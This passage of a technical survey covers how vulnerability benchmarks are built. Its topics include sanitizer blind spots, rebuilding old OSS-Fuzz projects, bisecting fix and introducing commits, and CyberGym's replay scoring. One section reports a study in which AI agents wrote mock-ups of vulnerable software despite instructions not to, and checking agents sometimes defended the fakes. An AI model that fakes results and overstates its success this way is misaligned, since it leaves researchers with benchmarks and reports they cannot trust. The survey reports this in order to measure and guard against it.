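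ASan, MSan and TSan cannot share a build, because each needs its own memory layout and run-time library. UBSan doesn't change the memory layout, so it can be combined with any of them. Running all four on an ordinary program therefore takes three builds, for example ASan with UBSan, MSan alone and TSan alone. Two-sided replay needs these builds for both versions of the program, which makes six. Reproducing a crash from OSS-Fuzz takes only one build per version, because the record names the sanitizer that reported it. The build must use that same sanitizer, since an input that triggers an error report under MSan may run without one under ASan.

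### When the compiler removes the evidence

The compiler itself can prevent a report. Li and Su (2024), in *UBFUZZ*, give this example:

```
static int d[1] = {0};
int main() {
    int *b = &d[1];
    d[1] = 1;
    return *b;
}
```

The array has one element, `d[0]`, so both the write to `d[1]` and the read through `b` are out of bounds. At optimisation level `-O2`, GCC computes the program's return value, 1, at compile time and deletes both accesses before it inserts ASan's checks. ASan reports nothing because the compiled program no longer contains an out-of-bounds access.

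If the optimiser removes an out-of-bounds read, whether the sanitizer has missed an error depends on the label. "This source code is faulty" is still true, but "this program reads out of bounds" is false for that build. Turning optimisation off brings back some of these errors but not all, because GCC makes a few simplifications even at `-O0`. One UBSan check may find more errors at higher optimisation settings, because it relies on the optimiser to work out the size of objects. A sanitizer label is therefore reproducible only if the evaluation's builders record the compiler, its version and its options along with the input.

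Sanitizers also have bugs. Li and Su built a tool to look for errors that a sanitizer should report but doesn't. It makes a correct program faulty by inserting one statement, such as an assignment that moves an index past the end of an array. Then it compiles the program with a sanitizer in several ways, for example with GCC at `-O0` and `-O2`. If one version reports the error and another doesn't, the tool uses a debugger to check whether the second still executes the source location where the first stopped. If it does, the sanitizer probably has a bug; otherwise, the optimiser removed the error.

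In five months the tool found 31 such defects in the GCC and LLVM versions of ASan, UBSan and MSan. In one, GCC's ASan caught a stack overflow at `-O0` but had no check for it at `-O2`, although the bad read was still in the program. GCC's developers confirmed and fixed the defect.

Before this, misses had attracted little attention. Li and Su counted only 29 reports about sanitizer correctness in the two compilers' bug trackers over five years, and about two thirds of those concerned false alarms. This is probably because nobody has a reason to investigate when a sanitizer reports nothing. The 31 defects don't show how often real projects are affected, because the test programs were artificial. They do suggest that, when a known bug doesn't cause a crash, an easy precaution is to try the input again with a different compiler or optimisation level.

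*CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) collects 280 small C programs in which a compiler introduced a security problem. In 28 of them, the main problem is the loss of a run-time protection. In one example, UBSan's array-bounds check in Clang, with certain options, catches a direct read of `p->array[size]`, which is one element past the end. If the program first takes the address of that element and then reads through it, Clang leaves the check out, so UBSan doesn't report the same invalid read.

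### False alarms and harmless errors

A sanitizer's report is much stronger evidence of a bug than a clean run is of correct code. Serebryany and colleagues state that ASan has no false positives, and LLVM's manual advises anyone who thinks they have found one to look again. Early versions produced a few. In one case, correct code read the first and third bytes of a three-byte structure, and the compiler merged them into one four-byte read, which ASan reported as an overflow. The team fixed this by partly disabling that optimisation when ASan is on.

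ASan can still give false reports in one case, according to its current manual. A C++ vector, a list that can grow, often reserves more memory than its elements need, and ASan can mark the unused part as off limits. If a library compiled without ASan adds an element, it doesn't update the mark, so the next legitimate read of that element can cause a false report. Builders who cannot compile every library with ASan can turn this check off with `detect_container_overflow=0`, but they will then miss real errors of the same type.

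A correct sanitizer report can still lead to a wrong label if the fuzz target passes data that the real program would never pass. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis compared two ways of fuzzing nine open-source GPU programs. Fuzzing individual GPU functions found 6 of 14 known GPU-side bugs. It also produced 16 false positives, because the inputs included values, such as negative sizes, that the surrounding program rejects. Fuzzing the whole programs found all 14 bugs with no false positives. The same problem can arise in ordinary C code when a fuzz target calls an internal function directly.

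Harmless errors are the main difficulty with UBSan. In *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026) compiled almost an entire Linux desktop with GCC's UBSan and performed 59 everyday tasks, such as opening a document or watching a video. This produced nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries. Logging into the desktop alone produced more than 500. Most warnings came from the graphics library Mesa, and most concerned virtual table pointers, hidden fields that C++ programs use to find the right function for an object.

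The two researchers did not examine the source code, so nobody knows how many of these warnings point to serious defects. But a pipeline that labelled code vulnerable whenever UBSan printed a warning would label much of the software on an ordinary desktop vulnerable. In Weissberg and colleagues' set, UBSan accounts for only 7% of the crashes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts warnings in daily use and the other counts crashes that OSS-Fuzz recorded. Still, they show how much the number of "bugs" depends on which reports a team accepts.

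Some optional UBSan checks report code whose behavior is defined. Unsigned integers in C wrap around to zero when they exceed their maximum, and programmers use this deliberately. For example, `if (base + offset < base)` is a common test for whether an addition has wrapped around. With the unsigned overflow check on, UBSan reports this line whenever the addition wraps. If a developer fixed a length bug by adding such a test, the fixed version would fail two-sided replay because UBSan would report the added line. Clang has an option to ignore this pattern. If the integers are signed, overflow is undefined, and the compiler may delete the test.

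A team should decide in advance which types of report support which label. A UBSan report of signed overflow is good evidence for the label "this input triggers an integer overflow". It is weak evidence for "this function is vulnerable", because the wrong number must also cause harm, for instance by being used as a buffer size.

The table matches each class of bug with the sanitizer that detects it and the gap that is most likely to affect a label.

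| Bug class | Sanitizer | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside a heap, stack or global object | ASan | Jumps past the redzone; spare room in the allocation; libraries without ASan |
| Overflow from one field of an object into another | UBSan (bounds check) | Works only where the compiler can determine the array's size |
| Use of freed memory | ASan | Memory that has left the quarantine and has a new owner |
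| Use of uninitialized memory | MSan | False alarms unless every library has MSan |
| Signed overflow, invalid shift, integer division by zero | UBSan | Exit code 0 by default; many reports without known harm |
| Data race | TSan | Both accesses must occur in the run |
| Bad address in the Linux kernel | KASAN | Same limits as ASan; the report appears only in the kernel log |
| Bad address in GPU memory | NVIDIA's memory checker | Cannot run together with the checkers for races and uninitialized memory |
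| Missing permission check or other logic flaw | None | Needs a different oracle |

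## Rebuilding old software and reproducing its crashes

A sanitizer can only report errors in a program that runs, and many of the programs behind these labels are years old. Their source code is usually still available, because version control keeps every revision. But a build also downloads libraries, compilers and tools, and these change or disappear even if the project's code stays the same. Nourry and Higo (2026) call this environment decay in *RELAY*.

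### From a bug report to a replayable crash

Turning an OSS-Fuzz report into a crash that anyone can replay takes seven steps:

1. Check out the project's source code at the commit that crashed.
2. Check out every library that the build compiles, at the version in use at the time. If no record gives the version, use the last commit before the date of the crash.
3. Use the compiler and base image of the time. (A base image is the packaged operating system on which a build starts.)
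4. Redirect downloads whose addresses no longer work.
5. Build the fuzz target with the sanitizer that the report names.
6. Replay the input on this version, which must crash, and on the fixed version, which must not.
7. Save both versions as container images, which hold the program and everything needed to run it and compile it again.

The second step is difficult. ImageMagick, a toolkit for editing images, relies on 15 separate components, and its old build script often fails on their current versions. OSS-Fuzz's official reproduction tool resets only the main project to its old version. It also replaces the source code after the build environment is set up, which discards any changes the setup made to that code. ARVO, the system by Mei and colleagues, instead intercepts the download commands so that each one fetches the old version, and the rest of the build runs as the project's developers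 wrote it.

ARVO searches the build log for errors to find dead downloads. If the missing file is used only for documentation or fuzzing, ARVO changes the command so that the build continues without it. If the compiler needs the file, a person looks for a new address, and ARVO stores the replacement as a rule for other builds. When PCRE, a text-matching library, moved to GitHub, every script with the old address broke, but one rule can repair them. The team found only 53 distinct missing resources in eight years of reports.

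### How much each repair contributes

Mei and colleagues tried both tools on 100 random OSS-Fuzz issues. The official tool reproduced 37 and ARVO 81.

| Components in the build | ARVO's successes | Official tool's successes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41 of 47 | 27 of 47 |
| Two to four | 19 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Five to ten | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| More than ten | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

The official tool failed on all 24 issues with five or more components, so a dataset that relies on it will mostly contain simple programs. The 2,219 vulnerabilities that appear in both ARVO and OSV's OSS-Fuzz records have 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole.

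The team then switched off three of ARVO's features: old dependency versions, the matching base image, and the repair of dead downloads. With all three off, ARVO reproduced 34 issues, about as many as the official tool. Restoring only the download repairs raised this to 37, only the base image to 42, and only the old dependency versions to 46. Restoring all three raised it to 81. Fixing one cause of decay therefore helps little, because a typical old build has several.

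### Decay after the first repair

Software that builds today may not build a year later. For RootSink, Sijwali and colleagues tried to build the software for 60 of ARVO's bugs from source, and both versions built in only 13 cases, but ARVO's saved images reproduced all 100 crashes in a random sample. The images are in one person's account on Docker Hub, a public hosting service, and nobody has archived them elsewhere. If the account disappeared, most of RootSink's crashes would be hard to replay.

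Nourry and Higo ran ARVO's procedure on 14,159 OSS-Fuzz cases, and 69.7% failed somewhere between the build and the final replay. This rate isn't directly comparable with ARVO's 81 successes in 100, because the larger set includes projects in Rust, Go, Python and Java, while ARVO's published dataset covers only C and C++.

Many of the failures have the same symptoms. Nourry and Higo sorted 4,513 of them into groups, and the 161 groups with at least five cases contained 71% of the failures. The researchers therefore had a language model write reusable repair rules. One rule reads the name of a missing Rust compiler version from the error message and installs it, which restored 22 cases in seven projects. The rules may change only the build environment, because changing the program's source, the input, the fuzz target or the sanitizer settings could hide the bug or create a different one.

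On a test set of 50 failures, the rules restored about as many builds as AI agents that worked on each case separately. The two methods succeeded on different cases, and together they restored 37 to 39. On another 57 cases that the rules had failed to repair, agents restored 10 to 16.

Even exact version records may not be enough to recreate the old environment. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 1,820 failed OSS-Fuzz builds from December 2022 to June 2026. With the recorded versions restored, only 128 failed at the same stage with the same error message.

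Many OSS-Fuzz bugs come from environments running Ubuntu 16.04, whose standard C library is too old for current AI agents. For CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues moved the affected programs to a newer operating system, then checked again that each input triggered its bug on the vulnerable version and not on the patched one.

### Wrong records in OSS-Fuzz

Nearly half of the cases that ARVO failed to reproduce had nothing to do with decay. The program built, but the vulnerable version didn't crash or the "fixed" version still did. To find out whether ARVO was at fault, Mei and colleagues also ran the original programs that OSS-Fuzz had archived. This is how they identified the 14.5% of records that were wrong. The errors are of three kinds:

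- The crash does not occur reliably, for example because it depends on the timing of two threads, or it came from a fault in OSS-Fuzz itself.
- The fix lies outside the range of commits that OSS-Fuzz recorded.
- The newest version of the project still crashes, as it did for more than 300 supposedly fixed bugs.

In one case, OSS-Fuzz attributed the fix for a heap buffer overflow to a commit that changed only a README file. ARVO searched the project's history and found the real fix, a commit made nearly two years later that corrected the size of a memory copy. Until that commit, attackers could find a working input in the public report for a vulnerability that only appeared to be fixed.

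OSS-Fuzz only checks whether the crash still occurs, so it can wrongly record a fix when the crash disappears for another reason. A dataset that accepted the README commit as the fix would label the code after that commit as safe, even though it is still vulnerable.

### Runs without a crash

A replay can end without a sanitizer report because the bug is absent, because it wasn't triggered this time, or because the program never processed the input. RootSink's log check rules out the last possibility, so a run that fails silently never counts as clean. For a Linux kernel bug, the program that triggers it must run for its full time.

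*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 344 bugs in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, makes a similar distinction. It classifies missing files, unrecognised options, exhausted memory and timeouts as infrastructure failures. A timeout on the fixed version is enough to exclude a bug from the benchmark.

Crashes that occur only sometimes are a bigger problem in the kernel than in most OSS-Fuzz projects. Google's syzbot service fuzzes the kernel and often publishes a short program, called a reproducer, that should trigger the crash. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) notes that reproducers vary in reliability, especially for race conditions.

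Mei and colleagues tried ARVO's method on 144 random syzbot reports. For 44 of them, the recorded commit was no longer reachable from the kernel's main history. They reproduced the crash for 78 of the other 100. Only two failed to build, since the kernel is a single codebase with a uniform build system. The remaining 20 built and ran but did not crash before the time limit, usually because the bug was a race condition.

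Running an input several times raises the chance of reproducing an intermittent crash. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which presents a benchmark of recent kernel crashes, allows five attempts per bug. If an input triggers its bug in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Five attempts miss a bug with *p* = 0.3 about 17% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.05 about 77% of the time. A benchmark limited to five attempts will therefore exclude most races that trigger this rarely.

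The same formula gives the number of clean runs the fixed version needs. If a patch does nothing and *p* is 0.3, two runs will still both be clean 49% of the time. Two runs, as in RootSink, are therefore enough for a crash that occurs every time but are weak evidence that a race has been fixed. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 9 clean runs at *p* = 0.3 and 59 at *p* = 0.05. Repeated runs of the vulnerable version give an estimate of *p*.

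Lee and colleagues accept the vulnerable version if at least one of several runs crashes in the expected way, but they accept the fixed version only if the patch blocks the crash in every run.

With enough runs, races may be no harder to reproduce than other bugs. *SyzHarness* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model narrows the search and a fuzzer then tries many inputs. The tool reproduced 19 of 24 race conditions (79%) and 59 of 76 other kernel bugs (78%). The bugs came from kernelCTF, Google's reward scheme for kernel exploits, so they may be easier to trigger than the average syzbot report.

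### Planting known bugs in other versions

A benchmark's builders can put an old bug back into newer code instead of restoring the old software. One program can then contain many known bugs, which is useful for comparing fuzzers. Magma, a benchmark built this way, started with 118 bugs in seven programs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which is largely manual. A person works out which part of a fix to reverse, restores the faulty code, and adds a canary, a small check that records when the bug's conditions hold.

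For the pjsip bug, a benchmark builder would restore the old length check and place a canary just before it. The fuzzer reaches the bug when the program gets to the canary, and triggers the bug when `attr_val_len <= pdu_len` and `pdu_len < attr_val_len + 4`, because the old check then accepts a message that the corrected one would reject. The canary would also record over-reads that ASan misses because the buffer has spare room. *Magma* (2020) describes a mode that stops the program as soon as a canary's condition holds, as an ideal sanitizer would.

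Planted bugs can also stop working when the program around them changes. Magma had grown to 138 bugs, but when the team updated its programs, 57 of the bugs no longer fitted the new code. The team repaired most of these and dropped 11, which left 127. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers reached 77 bugs and triggered 43. The tests did not show that the other 84 can still be triggered, and a later change elsewhere in the program might have made some of them impossible to trigger. Magma's new version can collect triggering inputs, each of which would prove that its bug still works.

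ARVO already has a recorded input that triggers each bug, so it can automatically put known bugs back into a single version of a project. It reverses their fixes, compiles different combinations, and keeps a bug only if its input still causes the intended crash. Mei and colleagues tried this on 34 projects, and the five most productive ones yielded 145 working bugs in 100 files.

Most attempts can still fail. In ghostpdl, which includes the document interpreter Ghostscript, 45 of 177 attempts succeeded. In 63 of the 132 failures, the input triggered a shallower bug first, and the program stopped before reaching the intended one. In another 27, the fix did not reverse cleanly because the surrounding code had changed, and in the other 42, the recorded input no longer triggered the bug. Planting fewer bugs together might make some of the 63 succeed, if the shallower bug was also planted.

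### Environments built by AI agents

Most vulnerabilities outside OSS-Fuzz have no ready-made fuzz target, and many have no public input. Since 2025, several teams have used AI agents to supply what is missing. For *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one agent built the program, a second found or wrote a crashing input, and a third prepared the patch. Of the initial 898 C and C++ vulnerabilities with sanitizer reports, 200 (22%) passed every stage.

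The build stage succeeded in 81.7% of cases, the input stage in 39.4% of those, and the patch stage in 69.2% of the cases that passed both. Finding the input was the hardest part because many bug reports omit it or describe it inaccurately. For PHP, whose interpreter is large and complex, the input stage succeeded in only 9.7% of cases. A later check found problems in 17 of the 200, which the team corrected by choosing a different starting commit.

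An agent's own claim of success is much weaker evidence. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 554 recent vulnerabilities in 15 programming languages. The system reported 499 successes, but 187 of these failed a manual check. In 94 cases the agents had written a mock-up of the vulnerable software instead of obtaining the real code, despite instructions not to. For 42 of those, the real source was unavailable, for example because its owner had deleted it. Other tests only searched the source code for a text pattern, without attempting an attack.

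The 312 confirmed cases are 56% of the total. The team reports 66% because it excludes vulnerabilities that nobody could have reproduced. Many of the mock-ups began when an agent decided early on that the real program was too complex to build. Later agents accepted that decision, and the agent responsible for checking the result sometimes defended it.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using separate agents to write and check each PoC. The checking agent reruns the PoC in a fresh workspace and cannot see the writing agent's reasoning. The team tested the system on 96 true and 96 false bug reports and verified the PoCs by hand.

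| Agent and model | Valid PoCs for 96 true reports | Rejections of 96 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 62 | 82 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 61 | 92 |

The test favours AnyPoC somewhat, because it had already rejected half of the false reports during an earlier bug hunt. But the result is similar for the other half, which humans reported: AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of 48 with the two models, while the plain agents rejected 3 and 8. The gain in valid PoCs is less consistent. On true reports from humans, AnyPoC raised the count from 17 to 24 with Opus but only from 24 to 26 with GPT-5.2-Codex.

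Success rates also depend heavily on the starting material. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system reproduced 82.9% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark and 54.3% in another. For SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues gave their agents a working input with each bug report, which removed the hardest step of the earlier SEC-bench. The agents still had to rebuild a browser engine or kernel at the right revision and adjust the build until the crash matched the report. Separate scripts then reran the input on both versions, so an agent's claim alone could not add a bug to the benchmark.

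## Finding the commits that introduced and fixed a bug

A replayed crash shows that one version of a program is faulty. To label the other versions, a benchmark's builders need the commit that introduced the bug and the commit that fixed it. The fix commit also serves as the reference answer in repair tasks. OSS-Fuzz usually narrows the fix only to a range of commits, because it tests most projects about once a day and any commit since the last crashing build could have stopped the crash.

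### Searching for the fix by bisection

Builders can find the fix by bisecting the range of commits. They build the middle version and replay the crashing input. If the program still crashes, the fix came later; if it runs cleanly, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. Each test halves the range, so *n* candidate commits take at most log₂ *n* tests, rounded up.

| Candidate commits | Versions to build and test |
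|---|---|
| 14 | 4 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 15,000 | 14 |

Mei and colleagues give an example from ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz found a crash that was gone by the next day. It recorded the commit it had just tested as the fix, but that commit only edited the ChangeLog, a text file that lists changes. Developers had made 14 commits, touching 83 files, between the crash and the clean run. Bisection needs four builds to find which of them fixed the bug.

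ARVO chooses the library versions for each of those builds by date, because OSS-Fuzz's records don't cover the versions in the middle of a range.

When a version in the middle won't build, ARVO tries a neighbouring commit. If most of the range fails to build, it tests the commits one by one, which is much slower and may not identify the right commit. Suppose commit 40 crashes, commits 41 to 44 don't build, and commit 45 runs cleanly. The fix could be any of the five commits from 41 to 45, and replaying the crash can't show which.

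Failed builds also make the search longer. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines syzbot's searches through the Linux kernel's history. The searches that took longer than average needed 30 tests, while the formula predicts 14, mostly because kernels failed to compile or boot.

Git can run the search automatically with a script that tests one version at a time. According to Git's manual, exit code 0 means the version is in the old state, and codes from 1 to 127 mean the new state, except for 125, which makes Git skip the version. In a search for a fix, the old state is the crash, so the script has to return 0 when the program crashes. It also has to return 125 when the build fails, because the build tool `make` normally exits with code 2 after an error, and if the script returned that code, Git would treat the version as fixed.

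According to the Linux kernel documentation, a single wrong verdict makes the rest of the search continue in the wrong range of commits. This matters most for crashes that occur only sometimes. A search through 1,000 commits tests about ten versions. If five of them contain the bug and the input triggers it in 30% of runs, five replays per version catch it in all five only about 40% of the time. After a miss, the search returns a commit that is too early, and versions that are still vulnerable get the label "fixed". One precaution that takes little compute is to replay the input many more times on the commit that the search returns.

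### How often the search finds the real fix

Mei and colleagues compared ARVO's fixes with OSV's for the 2,219 vulnerabilities that appear in both. They split these by whether the two fixes matched, then checked 100 random cases from each group by hand.

| Fix named by ARVO and OSV | Share of vulnerabilities | ARVO correct | OSV correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 66.61% | 97% | 97% |
| Partly the same | 12.48% | 93% | 93% |
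| Different | 20.91% | 63% | 32% |

The overall accuracy is the average of the three groups, weighted by their shares:

```
ARVO:  0.6661 × 97% + 0.1248 × 93% + 0.2091 × 63% = 89.4%
OSV:   0.6661 × 97% + 0.1248 × 93% + 0.2091 × 32% = 82.9%
```

With 100 cases per group, the sampling error on ARVO's figure is about three percentage points either way. The choice of cases adds more uncertainty, because nobody has measured the accuracy of the fixes for the 3,919 vulnerabilities that only ARVO contains. These have about 5.9 dependencies on average, far more than the shared ones. If their fixes were only 63% accurate, as in the group with different fixes, ARVO's overall accuracy would be about 73%.

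OSV is less accurate when the two sources list different fixes, partly because it also accepts fixes that maintainers report. In two cases, the reported fixes were plausible patches that had nothing to do with the bug. Neither source had the correct fix in 22 of the 100 cases where they differed.

Most of the commits that ARVO wrongly identifies as fixes stop the crash without fixing the bug. Such a commit might change the fuzz target so that the input no longer reaches the faulty code, or a build setting so that the compiler leaves that code out. For example, if pjsip's developers had made their fuzz target reject short messages before correcting the old length check, some crashing inputs would no longer have caused a crash. Bisection with those inputs would then have returned that commit as the fix, although every application that used the library would still have been vulnerable.

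Agreement between ARVO and OSV does little to rule out this error, since both rely largely on replay. Mei and colleagues attribute all the wrong fixes in the first two groups to changes in the fuzz target or build settings. They count seven such cases, though the percentages work out to ten. Builders can look for the error by checking which files the fix changes. Sijwali and colleagues accept a crash into RootSink's most reliable tier only if its fix changes code other than tests.

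The "fixed" version can also differ from the vulnerable one by more than the fix, as it did in 28 of the 29 ARVO images that Sijwali and colleagues checked. They therefore applied each fix by itself to the vulnerable version and replayed the input. Of 1,763 crashes from ARVO, the fix alone stopped 1,238 and failed to stop 123. The other 402 remain untested, often because the fix did not apply cleanly to the older code or the patched code did not build.

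### Which part of the fix matters

A correct fix commit still doesn't show where the mistake was. Most fixes in ARVO are small, with a median of six added lines and two removed, but a few are so large that the averages are 229 and 115. To find the part that matters, Sijwali and colleagues test the fix one hunk at a time:

1. Rebuild the vulnerable version and confirm that the input still crashes it.
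2. Apply the smallest hunk outside the test code, without the rest of the fix.
3. Rebuild the program and replay the input.
4. If the crash remains, undo the hunk and try the next smallest.
5. Stop at the first hunk that prevents the crash, and record its location as a tested repair site.

This worked for 1,275 of the 1,954 reproduced crashes, or 65%. That figure overstates how well the test distinguishes between hunks, because 749 of those fixes had only one hunk of code, leaving only about 525 cases where the test selected one from several. The test also stops at the first success, so another hunk might have worked equally well. Because it starts with the smallest hunk, it may favour a short guard over a longer repair of the underlying mistake.

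The other 679 crashes have no tested site. Some fixes probably need two hunks together, such as when one hunk adds a function and another calls it. A successful test can also be spurious if the patching tool puts a hunk in a place that only resembles the original. Sijwali and colleagues repeated 1,145 successful tests with exact matching and withdrew 46 of them.

Two raters examined 53 of the tested sites, without knowing how the dataset had classified them, to check whether each was the actual defect. One rater judged that 68% were, and the other 92%. The raters were co-authors who had not built the dataset, and neither was a security specialist. They could see the developers' fix, which contains every tested site, so they may have favoured those sites.

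For some bugs, a sanitizer also reports where the program allocated or freed the memory that it later misused. The raters were much more sceptical of these locations, judging only 8% and 14% of 51 to be the defect. Running parts of the fix is therefore a better guide to the root cause than the sanitizer's report.

A comparison with the PatchBench dataset is less favourable to the hunk test. PatchBench's builders chose each patch by hand because it repairs the root cause. Of 22 tested sites for bugs in both datasets, eight were in or near a function that PatchBench's patch changes, six were elsewhere in a file that it changes, and eight were in other files. The eight sites in other files aren't necessarily wrong, because a bug can have more than one valid repair. But a benchmark that gave credit only for the tested site would reject some good answers.

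### Tracing the introducing commit through the text of the fix

The usual method for finding the commit that introduced a bug doesn't involve running code. SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005, starts from the lines that the fix deleted or rewrote. It uses Git's blame command to find the last commit that changed each line, and treats these commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

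In pjsip, SZZ would trace the old length check back to the last commit that changed it. That commit is the right answer if it introduced the mistake, but not if it only renamed a variable in that line. SZZ would also trace the other lines the fix changed back to commits that may have nothing to do with the bug.

SZZ has no lines to trace when a fix only adds code, such as a missing check. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), Lyu, Kang and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of fixing and introducing commits that Linux developers had recorded. SZZ could not trace 17.47% of the fixes.

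Blame also fails when code moves to another file. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that made pac4j, a Java library for user logins, accept unsigned identity tokens (CVE-2021-44878). The faulty code dates from August 2016. A developer moved it to a new file in November 2018, and the fix came in December 2021. Blame stops at the commit that created the new file, so a dataset that relied on blame would label more than two years of vulnerable versions as safe.

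Later methods add language models to SZZ or replace its search. The table gives their F1 scores on a sample of 200 Linux fixes used in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) and on VICBench's 100 vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C++.

| Method | Linux fixes | VICBench |
|---|---|---|
| SZZ | 54% | – |
| V-SZZ, which follows each line back to its earliest version | 49% | 33.3% (40 vulnerabilities) |
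| LLM4SZZ, which uses a language model to judge lines and commits | 64% | 40.1% |
| Agent by Risse and Böhme | 81% | – |

The lower scores on VICBench are probably partly due to its longer fixes, which average 39 lines and so include more irrelevant lines for git blame to trace. Lu and colleagues also report 89.3% for their own agent, but that agent helped produce the labels.

Risse and Böhme's agent receives the history of every file that the fix changed and searches it for short pieces of text. One fix only added a null-pointer check, so SZZ had no line to trace. The agent took a function's name from the commit message, searched for it, and found the commit that introduced the function.

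The agent was right on 87 of 100 Linux fixes made after the model's training data ended. In four of the 13 failures, the bug came from a file that the fix didn't touch, so the correct commit was not among the candidates. In three others, the developers' label was doubtful.

### Replaying the input on older versions

Replaying the input can also help find the commit that introduced a bug, but this is harder than finding the fix. The fix often lies within a day or so of the last crash, while the bug may have been introduced years earlier, in code the input wasn't designed for. Syzbot replays the input on older and older kernel releases until one doesn't crash, then bisects the commits between that release and the next. Gu and colleagues compared Syzbot's results for 1,070 bugs with the commits developers had named. Syzbot identified the right commit for 34% of the bugs, the wrong one for 41%,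 and none for 25%.

Half of the failures began when a kernel with the bug did not crash, which makes the bug look newer than it is. Another 30% began when a kernel without the bug crashed. Syzbot counted any crash as the target bug, so an unrelated crash could make the bug look older than it is.

Bursey, Sendner and colleagues explain one case of the first kind in *Meerkat*. The PoC triggers a kernel bug by making the 20th memory allocation fail. An unrelated commit had removed an earlier allocation, so on kernels from before that commit, the 21st has to fail instead. The unchanged PoC didn't trigger the bug on those kernels, so syzbot incorrectly identified the unrelated commit as the one that introduced the bug.

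The same team built a tool that adapts the PoC as it moves back through the history. It found the introducing commit for 87 of 150 bugs, compared with 53 for syzbot's method. Ignoring unrelated crashes without adapting the PoC raised syzbot's count only from 53 to 55, because a kernel that has already crashed for another reason never reaches the target bug. In 29 of the tool's failures, the code around the bug had changed too much or the older kernel lacked the check that detects it.

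The syzbot team acknowledges in *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) that this kind of search finds the commit that "surfaced the bug" and not the culprit. The error can spread into the developers' labels. Bursey and colleagues checked 200 of these labels and found 13 wrong. Some of the 13 named the commit that added an assertion, a check that stops the kernel when something is wrong. Syzbot often stops at such a commit because older kernels have the bug but not the assertion, and developers may accept its result without looking further back.

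### Replay on three versions

SecPRBench combines the two approaches. In each task, an AI system reviews the code change that introduced a vulnerability, so a wrong introducing commit would make the task meaningless. Yang and colleagues first had an agent trace each bug back from its fix, using blame and searches of the project's history. They then replayed the same PoC with the same command on three versions.

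| Version | Required result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the introducing commit | The target bug does not appear | The bug is older than this commit |
| Just after the introducing commit | The target bug appears | The commit is wrong, or the PoC doesn't work here |
| The same version with the later fix added | The target bug does not appear | The fix is wrong or incomplete |

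The third version is made by adding only the fix to the old code. It's needed because the project's own fixed version may contain years of other changes, any of which could have stopped the failure. If the fix doesn't apply cleanly, an agent has to adapt it. For memory errors, the sanitizer's report has to match the known root cause. Failed builds, timeouts and unrelated crashes don't count as evidence.

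This test should catch the mistake in pac4j. The 2018 commit only moved the faulty code, so a PoC that sends an unsigned token through the library's public interface would also succeed on the version before it. The test would miss the mistake in the kernel example, because the PoC fails before the blamed commit, works after it, and stops working after the real fix, as the test requires. Tracing from the fix helps in that case, because it is unlikely to lead to a commit that removed an allocation in a different part of the kernel.

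Mechanical checks, mainly this replay, settled 217 of SecPRBench's 265 cases (82%), and people decided the other 48. For one of the 217, from the video library FFmpeg, a comparison of the source code replaced the replay of the repaired version. Yang and colleagues chose the 265 cases from 768 candidates, so the 82% is not the whole method's success rate. Mechanical checks settled 28 of 29 cases in OpenSSL but only 18 of 27 in Firefox.

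## Checking that an input triggers the intended bug

A bug-reproduction task for an AI system usually comes with a recorded PoC and the crash report it produced. The system writes its own PoC, and the benchmark has to check whether the new input triggers the same bug. A crash alone doesn't prove that it does, because an old version of a large C program often contains several bugs.

### What two-sided replay proves

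CyberGym decides by two-sided replay. If V is the vulnerable version, F the fixed version and *p* the input, the rule is:

```
pass(p) = 1   if p crashes V and p does not crash F
pass(p) = 0   otherwise
```

A pass proves that V and F behave differently on *p*, so some change between the two versions affects how the program handles *p*, but the pass doesn't show which change. The benchmark needs hit(*p*) instead, which is 1 if *p* triggers the target bug in V and 0 if it doesn't. An input can pass without triggering the target bug if V and F differ by more than the repair. An input that does trigger it can still fail, either because the repair is incomplete or because the program now runs past the first bug and reaches a second one.

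"Crash" also needs a definition. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) analysed a run in which exit codes 0 and 300 (a timeout) counted as "no crash" and every other code counted as a crash. Under that rule, an input passes if it makes V run out of memory and F hang, even though no sanitizer has reported anything.

### How CyberGym builds and scores its tasks

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took 1,368 of the vulnerabilities from ARVO and collected 139 newer ones from OSS-Fuzz. The construction has four steps:

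1. Bisect the commits of the last day before OSS-Fuzz recorded the fix, and take the first commit on which the recorded PoC no longer causes a sanitizer report.
2. Compile the program with a sanitizer before and after the fix.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4.1, turn the commit message into a description of the vulnerability that leaves out the repair. The median description has 24 words.
4. Drop the task if the commit message is too vague or covers several fixes, if the recorded PoC doesn't pass two-sided replay, or if another task has the same fix and a similar crash.

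Each task exists at four levels, which differ in how much the agent receives.

| Level | Material for the agent | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
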